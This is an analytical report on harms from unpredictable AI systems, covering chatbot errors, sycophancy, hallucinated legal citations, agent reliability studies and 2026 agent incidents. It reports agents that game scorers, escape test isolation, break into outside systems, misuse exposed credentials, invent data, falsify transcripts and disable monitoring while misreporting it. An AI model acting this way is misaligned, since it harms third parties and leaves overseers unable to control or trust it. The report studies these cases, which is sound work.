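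In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto at the full price and applied within a week, but got no refund. The airline did not give the discount after travel, a rule stated on a page linked from the chatbot's reply.

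In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02. The tribunal made two C$10 calculation errors in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been C$670.88.

Moffatt lost money because of the reply. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare. But we don't know whether a neural network wrote the reply. The tribunal said Air Canada had given it no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots selected from answers that employees had written. If Air Canada's chatbot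 did this, somebody had written a wrong answer or forgotten to update an old one.

Even if the chatbot used a neural network, the airline could have foreseen that customers would ask about refunds and checked the replies against its policy. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and rejected its argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The case is good evidence that people suffer when companies don't check their chatbots, but it reveals little about the harm caused by the unpredictability of neural networks.

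### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI's checks failed to reveal how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, would behave. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The model had become sycophantic, meaning that its replies were too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the replies flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

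OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

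A simplified example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Let q be the score a reply gets for quality, u the score for pleasing the user, and w the weight of the second score. The total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,u$$

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for pleasing the user, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

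| Weight of pleasing the user | Reward for the frank reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If the weight starts at 0.30 and two changes each add 0.05, either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead, but with both, training starts to favour flattery. A developer who tests the changes only one at a time will see nothing wrong.

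OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Automated tests of its behaviour found no problems, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. This trial was a poor check for sycophancy, because it measured whether users were pleased. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

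OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. So the failure was foreseeable in general, and a better procedure might have caught it. Still, the company ran its usual checks, and its employees did not realise how the finished model would behave until the public was using it. This is the best example here of developers being surprised by what training had produced.

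There is much less evidence of actual loss. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. The test hurt nobody, but the same reply could hurt a person who was really ill. The update was in full use for only a few days, and it would be very hard to show that it caused any later illness or rash decision.

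Plaintiffs have made much more serious claims about GPT-4o in lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Counting the death here would require establishing what the conversations contributed to it and what OpenAI knew about the risk. The boy died about two weeks before the April update, so the update can't have caused his death, even if the parents are right about the model.

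### Invented citations in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A language model that drafts a legal argument sometimes makes up decisions, with plausible names, dates and quotations. These are hallucinations, false statements that the model presents as true. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who collects examples of them, told AFP that legal citations always have the same format, so a model can easily produce fake ones. He added that no lawyer knows every past case, and the only way to find out whether one exists is to look it up (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

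The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes it in detail. The claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the false decisions. He punished them partly for defending the decisions instead of admitting the mistake.

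Penalties since then have varied a good deal. In May 2026 a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. A court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer who had cited invented cases, and ordered costs as well.

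Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where the use of AI was only suspected. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), it grew more than fourfold in the second half of 2025. The latest count comes from Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*:

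| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 690 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
| November 2026 | 2,334 |

The number of cases per quarter has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November and would reach about 200 at the same pace. The recent figures will probably increase a little, since Charlotin also adds decisions long after courts issue them. The database has gained 1,644 cases since mid-December 2025, but the four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, so about 250 of the additions seem to be older decisions.

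Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. He told Robert that he didn't think there were that many cases, "all things considered". The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many cases go uncounted, because courts overlook many fabrications and don't mention all those they notice. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Both views may be right, because the true number could be several times the known one and still be small compared with everything people file in court.

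We also can't use the database to work out how often a particular group makes this mistake. In June 2026, 1,116 of its roughly 1,600 cases came from the United States, where court records are easier to find. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 British entries, some disputed and some where nobody has shown that AI was involved. People without a lawyer account for 64% of these and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee doesn't know how many people in each group used AI without trouble, so we can't conclude from these figures that people without lawyers are more careless.

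Invented citations meet two of the three conditions fairly easily, because the model produces the falsehood and it harms people, including opposing parties who pay their lawyers to look for cases that don't exist. A judge in New York also warned that the false decisions could damage the reputations of the judges named as their authors.

But OpenAI had warned of this kind of failure when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, saying that the model sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. Users should also know this by now. The judge in Louisiana wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." The errors in that case were mostly due to the lawyer's neglect. A clerk had told him that his first draft contained invented quotations, but he asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

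Users can't tell which citations will be false. If a model invents 2% of its citations, independently of one another, a document with 20 citations has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98^20) of containing at least one invented citation. If exactly one is false and a lawyer checks three at random, she has an 85% chance (17 in 20) of missing it. A model that got every citation wrong would be much less dangerous, because she would stop using it after the first check.

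Specialised legal tools, which search a collection of real documents before they answer, reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. These rates are for answers to the researchers' test questions and don't measure what share of filed documents contain an error.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

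People often check a tool's work more carefully when the task seems harder. An accountant may trust an AI assistant to add up a column of figures but go over its tax advice line by line. This approach works with people, who seldom fail at simple things they have mastered, but it is risky with language models, which can fail at easy tasks.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several families of models on tasks that included addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. They compared the models' errors with how difficult people expected each task to be. The models did worse on harder tasks, but they also failed on some that people considered easy. The researchers found no level of difficulty below which a user could safely stop checking the answers.

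They also found that earlier models had often given an evasive or useless answer, which at least alerted the user, whereas newer models tended to give a plausible wrong one. People who checked the answers sometimes accepted wrong ones as correct, even on tasks they found easy. This bears on the second condition, because a developer's general warning that errors occur doesn't help users much if they can't tell where the errors are.

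The models in that study are now several generations old. Models from 2025 and 2026 are far better at mathematics and coding, and the fall in invented citations suggests that they make that mistake less often. That fall doesn't show whether the remaining errors are now confined to hard tasks. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with current models and include many tasks that look too easy to be worth testing. The Louisiana case gives a little evidence that models still fail at easy tasks. Checking that a quotation appears in a judgment is simple clerical work for a person who has the judgment, but in 2026 a lawyer relied on a chatbot to do it and the result was wrong.

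Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 presented known falsehoods as fact more often than the older GPT-5.2. Their figures don't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. GPT-5.4's rate, about one reply in 310, may be low enough for people to lose the habit of checking, as Uber's operator did. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as they become rarer.

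### What the incident databases count

Two projects try to record harm from all kinds of AI. The AI Incident Database groups news reports about the same event into a numbered incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for incidents. Their totals show which kinds of harm journalists are reporting, but are a poor measure of how dangerous AI is.

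These harms are difficult to count. The AI Incident Database lists a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as incident 1375, a number that gives a rough idea of the database's size. It attaches 45 reports to that incident, so counting reports instead of incidents would count the shooting 45 times. OpenAI said that a user later identified as the suspect had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, that an automated system had flagged the conversations, and that the company had banned the account after reviewing them. OpenAI did not tell the police before the attack because, it said, the conversations did not seem to show a credible and imminent threat.

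According to the entry's title, OpenAI "allegedly" did not alert the police. The complaint is about that decision and includes no claim that ChatGPT's output caused the attack. The software had also detected the conversations, so this is hardly a case of a network doing something its makers had not foreseen. The event belongs in a database of AI incidents, but counting it among the harms caused by unpredictability would be a mistake.

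Both projects depend on someone reporting the harm. A death on a public road gets a federal investigation, while a person who takes a chatbot's bad advice about a rash may never find out it was wrong. The number of recorded incidents can also rise because newspapers are paying more attention.

A count of incidents also has to be compared with the number of uses. If one medical chatbot causes 30 reported injuries in 3 million conversations and another causes 10 in 100,000, the first has three times as many entries in the database, but the second causes ten times as many reported injuries per conversation. The companies know how many conversations took place, but incident databases generally don't include that number.

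The databases also don't record whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. News reports seldom explain which tests a developer ran, what the results were or who decided to go ahead. We know these things about the Tempe crash because federal investigators could demand records from Uber, and about the GPT-4o update because OpenAI chose to publish an account of its mistake. For most of the other entries, no one outside the company can check whether the second condition holds.

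## What changes when an unpredictable model can act on its own?

A lawyer can read a chatbot's draft before filing it, though he may not. But an agent may send emails, change files or buy things on its own, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has seen it. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

### Why actions are riskier than answers

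If an agent organising a conference misreads the date, it may book the hall, the hotel and the caterer for the wrong week. The bookings are consistent, so nothing looks wrong until the guests complain. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, it will complete a 50-step task only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). An agent that notices its mistakes can do better, but it can't always undo them, because a firm can't discard a signed contract the way it can discard a bad slogan.

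When a model acts on its own, there may also be nobody checking its work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish agents that help a person from agents that replace one. A programmer who reads an assistant's code before using it can reject the bad parts, so an assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be useful. The same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that deals with customers on its own. In two failures they mention from ordinary use, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without the user's confirmation.

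### Does an agent do the same thing twice?

To measure how consistent agents are, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One set of 26 tasks involved requests to an airline, such as changing a booking. The other 165 tasks involved browsing the web, running code and reading files. Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of those attempts that succeeded on task t, and T is the number of tasks, the consistency score is

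$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

For a single task, this gives:

| Successes in five attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

As with the earlier formula for unpredictability, an agent that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts. One always succeeds on the same tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1, and the airline can send the requests it fails on to staff. The other succeeds three times out of five on every task, so it scores 0.04, and the airline can't tell which customers will get a wrong refund.

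Consistency was low in all the models. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task. A combined reliability score, which also covers rewording, technical faults and the agents' confidence in their own work, rose only slightly over about two years of releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the others.

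Newer models did estimate their overall chance of success more accurately and break fewer of the airline's rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. But an agent can correctly estimate that it succeeds 70% of the time and still be unable to identify which attempts failed. On the web and file tasks, newer models were no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

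The researchers set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, which means that much of the variation in those models must have come from sources other than random sampling. Providers did not offer this setting for reasoning models. The researchers also used only two sets of tasks, which is a narrow sample, and ran each with only one version of the software that connects a model to its tools. The low consistency scores are good evidence that accuracy alone doesn't describe an agent, but a company can't use them to predict how its own agent will behave.

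Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability will follow automatically as models improve. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from always succeeding. The researchers also accept that variety is useful for brainstorming.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5, given ten attempts at each task, succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On the other 42%, its results varied from one attempt to the next. The 78% is the relevant figure for someone who can inspect ten attempts, keep a good one and discard the others without consequences. A company whose agent acts on live accounts gets one attempt, and should care much more about the 36%.

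### Accidents and wrong aims

Inconsistent failures differ from failures in which an agent reliably does the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely its results are spread around that average. Suppose an office asks an agent to order 100 chairs. An agent that always orders 120 has a bias of 20 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 400. One that orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half has no bias and a variance of 400, so its mean squared error is also 400. The share of error that comes from variance is 0% for the first agent and 100% for the second.

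The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and repairs to real software. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

Answers with longer reasoning might be more inconsistent only because harder questions take longer. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were still more inconsistent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. They tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, but that trend was noisy.

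Averaging ten answers from a model cuts the variance to a tenth. This rarely works for actions, because an agent usually can't undo what it did and try again. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they steadily pursue a bad goal.

The measurements only partly support that prediction. A model that has learned something false about chemistry makes the same mistake every time, which counts as bias even though the model isn't pursuing a goal. The main tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe their models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They warn that bias could dominate when training rewards the wrong things, as in reward hacking.

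### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known weakness in software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. Roughly 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents joined even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside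 their assigned tasks.

Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, suggested that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Fortune quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do. METR concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce passing answers by a shortcut, but assumed the scorer would check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not put that check in place, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

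The agents, which had been running with reduced safeguards, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and invited staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour.

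The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents in the attack had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free model access, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The broad account is probably sound, but the exact figures are less certain.

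A test of one agent would probably have missed this behaviour. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The measurements of consistency and variance came from agents and models working alone, so they don't cover what agents do together.

The attack also does not much resemble an industrial accident, because hundreds of agents worked towards the same unwanted result for days. Their aim of getting a passing score came from the test itself, so the attack was closer to large-scale reward hacking than to a random error. Chance probably still affected the details, such as which agent first set up the message board.

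### Other organisations' systems

Anthropic made a similar disclosure at the end of July. Security tests normally give a model practice targets, but a mistake in the set-up let Anthropic's models reach real ones, and they broke into three organisations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), some of the tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports that the models used basic techniques and that none of the three organisations had noticed the break-ins. Anthropic halted external security evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

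People can be targets too. In August, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported a case involving fake identities and an attempt to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

In September an OpenAI agent was found to have bypassed the controls on part of the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened files that were not public, but there was no sign that it had seen patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). OpenAI's agents had accessed four Australian government websites in all and had written files inside the Medicare system. The company apologised.

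The cases in India exposed more sensitive material. On 15 October the country's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that several AI developers had told it about agents that went beyond their assigned tasks and entered Indian organisations' live systems. The agents read personal data and confidential business records. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that they used passwords and other credentials that people had left exposed. Agents found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations, so at least some of this behaviour was repeatable.

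A senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). Neither company responded to the newspaper's questions before publication. In one case, agents working with information from an American company ended up inside an Indian firm that did work for it. The official said the damage was relatively limited because the developers had found the activity in their own reviews and warned the government in time.

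Some attacks by agents are misuse and don't belong with these cases. CERT-In also found criminals using agents against Indian companies for money, and those agents did what their users wanted. In December an agent tried to steal credentials from the AI search company Perplexity, which blocked it, while related attacks succeeded at two other companies. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) calls the attacker autonomous, but someone could still have ordered the attack. Unless the attack went beyond what its operator intended, it was also misuse.

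### Invented sources and missing alerts

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour that it had found during training and testing over the previous months. In one test, an agent had to name lakes larger than 5 million square metres and cite a web page for its answer. It found the right lakes but had no page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that.

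Another agent had to find earnings figures for a California county. It used someone's exposed access key without permission, still failed to find the figures, and made some up, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes a model that wrote itself instructions to invent missing data and an agent that left itself a reminder to hide a mismatch.

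These cases caused much less obvious damage than the break-ins, and the company caught them before they could mislead a customer. They show how an ordinary request can lead to an action nobody had considered. Anyone who checked only the lake agent's answer would have found the right lakes and a working link. OpenAI responded with a new procedure for investigating and disclosing such behaviour. An analyst quoted by ABC News welcomed the procedure but noted that it was internal and voluntary.

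Two more incidents followed in October, this time during ordinary coding work by OpenAI's staff. An employee told an agent not to send any messages about its task, and the agent treated this as a reason to stop automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, another agent removed a monitoring system while moving a program, then told the user it hadn't. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that the models were already available to the public. The incidents harmed nobody outside the company, and OpenAI said it would make monitoring harder to disable.

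Most colleagues would have understood that "messages" in the employee's instruction meant messages to other people about the work, and would have left the alarm on. The incident resembles the rewording experiments with chatbots, except that an odd reading of a sentence changed a security system instead of an answer.

### Paused training and a shelved model

Unpredictable agents have also delayed their developers' work. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed limits on its internet access during training.

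OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Engadget says the model was reportedly more deceptive in internal tests than earlier models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that it had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. Both explanations could be true, since an agent may exceed its authority and then conceal it.

The shelved release is a good example of a drawback of unpredictability. OpenAI may have been able to use scaling laws to predict the training loss roughly, but it learned only from testing the finished model that it would not release it. The tests may well have prevented harm to customers. OpenAI's slower work on the earlier GPT-6 Astra is a less clear example. According to Engadget, the company was worried partly because that model was very good at hacking. A developer may want to delay a dangerous model even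 if its behaviour is easy to predict.

### Were the tests simply badly set up?

Poor security could explain much of this. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). IANS, a security consultancy, blames the company's response to the incident in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Anthropic had set up its tests incorrectly. The Indian organisations had left passwords exposed, and CERT-In described the weaknesses as conventional.

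The objection is right that better passwords and properly isolated tests would have stopped many of these incidents, whatever the agents tried. But the incidents also required an agent that used a security gap without permission, and poor security doesn't explain why an agent would do that. When a script written by a programmer fails to look up earnings figures, it stops or reports an error. It doesn't start using a stranger's access key, because no line of the program tells it to.

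Whether anyone foresaw this depends on how specific a warning has to be. Researchers had known about reward hacking for years, and OpenAI had seen its models escape from tests weeks earlier. This report judged harm to users, above, by whether the developer's checks covered that kind of failure. By the same standard, much of the Hugging Face case looks like neglect.

The scale and organisation of the attack are harder to dismiss. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her surprise is weaker evidence than the survey on emergent misalignment because she wrote after the attack.

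A general warning may also be too vague to act on effectively. An engineer who knows that agents sometimes cheat has a reason to isolate them, as OpenAI tried to do, but she still doesn't know which shared part of the system a thousand agents will use to communicate. To block that route in advance, she needs either a more detailed forecast or isolation that works without one.

The causes remain uncertain. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs encouraged such behaviour or whether it appeared suddenly. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that, after the October incidents, OpenAI said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for what its agents had done. Without an explanation, a developer can expect more unauthorised actions but has little basis for predicting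 which model will take them, or when.

### From tests to ordinary use

A test incident shows what can happen under certain conditions, but not how often it will happen to customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reduced safeguards and were given hacking tasks, some of them impossible. Few customers would create similar conditions. OpenAI (2026) said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

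OpenAI wrote in a report quoted by CyberScoop that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems "can drop over 100x" when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. The company also found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

The drop is reassuring, but we can't tell how many attacks would remain without knowing the original rate. Suppose an agent attacked a system in one of every 1,000 test runs. A hundredfold drop would reduce this to one in 100,000, and if customers used the agent 10 million times a month, there would still be about 100 attacks a month. If the original rate was one in a million, we would expect one attack every ten months. The phrase "can drop" also allows for a smaller improvement in some situations.

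Ordinary use has risks that a test may leave out, because customers give agents access to private files, payment details and company databases. The Replit assistant deleted a real company's data, though no one had asked it to hack anything. The two agents that disabled monitoring in October were also doing routine work rather than a hacking test, although they ran inside OpenAI and may have had different tools and permissions from a customer's agents.

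Counting published incidents does not show how often they happen either. The companies chose what to disclose, and most of the organisations that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents entered had not detected the intrusions, so there may be other incidents that nobody has found. Replaying old coding sessions, as Williams and colleagues did, could show how often common misbehaviour happens, but probably not how often very rare attacks do.

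## Can the harm be reduced without losing the benefit?

One way to prevent surprises is to make a model less variable, for instance by lowering its temperature. This would not be worth doing if it also made the model less inventive. Experiments suggest that randomness and inventiveness are only weakly related, so developers may be able to reduce the harm in other ways and still get varied ideas.

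### Does a higher temperature make a model more creative?

People often describe temperature as a language model's creativity setting. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, using Llama 2-Chat, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They prompted it with "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, and also had it write a story with greedy decoding for comparison. Then 36 people each read five stories from a set of 31 and rated, among other things, how hard each was to follow and how novel it was compared with the greedy-decoding story.

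Stories written at higher temperatures were slightly more novel but slightly harder to follow. Each unit of temperature added about 0.31 points of novelty on a scale from 1 to 5, so going from 0 to 2 would add about 0.6 points. The same increase would make the stories about 0.5 points harder to follow.

The researchers also generated 100 stories at each temperature and compared their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network calculates from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A higher temperature mostly helped the model reach its more unusual stories in fewer attempts. The stories written at high temperatures were not generally much further from the standard story than those written at low temperatures.

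The study was small and tested only one model, now several generations old, with one prompt. The researchers also limited each choice to the 50 most likely tokens, because the text quickly deteriorates otherwise, and this limit may have hidden part of temperature's effect. But if temperature makes so little difference, a baker who wants more original slogans may do better to change her prompt than to raise the temperature.

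### Do different models have the same ideas?

She could also ask several models, but this helps only if their ideas differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models. It compared replies by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

When one model answered the same request several times, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used some of the same phrases, such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from Alibaba wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

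Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures have no suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of replies to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But "time is a river" and "time is a thief" are different ideas, and they still get a high score because both are short metaphors about time. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took replies from the original study and measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas:

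| Pairs of replies to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in the original study | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, as sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as sorted by a clustering program | 61% | 32% |

Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question. That doesn't explain all of it, since the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated replies as only a reference for the scale.

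Nobody in this dispute knows how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from the public, but suspected that language models had written most of them. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may reflect human habits.

Rewording the request made the replies more varied. In one of the most effective versions, the researchers told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies the researchers could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

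The metaphors show that a model's ideas can be easy to predict even when its wording is not. Hardly anyone could guess the exact sentence, but a guess that the metaphor would be a river would usually be right. Making such a model's wording more random would not necessarily give its user many new ideas.

### Better stories that are more alike

Models can also affect how varied people's own work is. For Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. The table compares the stories with those of people who worked alone:

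| Help available | Novelty | Usefulness | Similarity to other stories in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five ideas | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

Usefulness here means how well the story suited its readers and whether it could become a published book. Similarity is scored from 0 to 100, but the scores for stories by people who worked alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were about a tenth of that range. Ratings rose most for writers who had done badly on a separate test of creativity, and rose little for the most creative writers.

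AI's help is worth having for a person who needs one good story. An editor who reads a thousand submissions in search of something unusual may be worse off, even though the average submission is better. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites two other studies that found the same pattern. In one, essays by people added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did. In the other, ideas people developed with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas people brainstormed without it.

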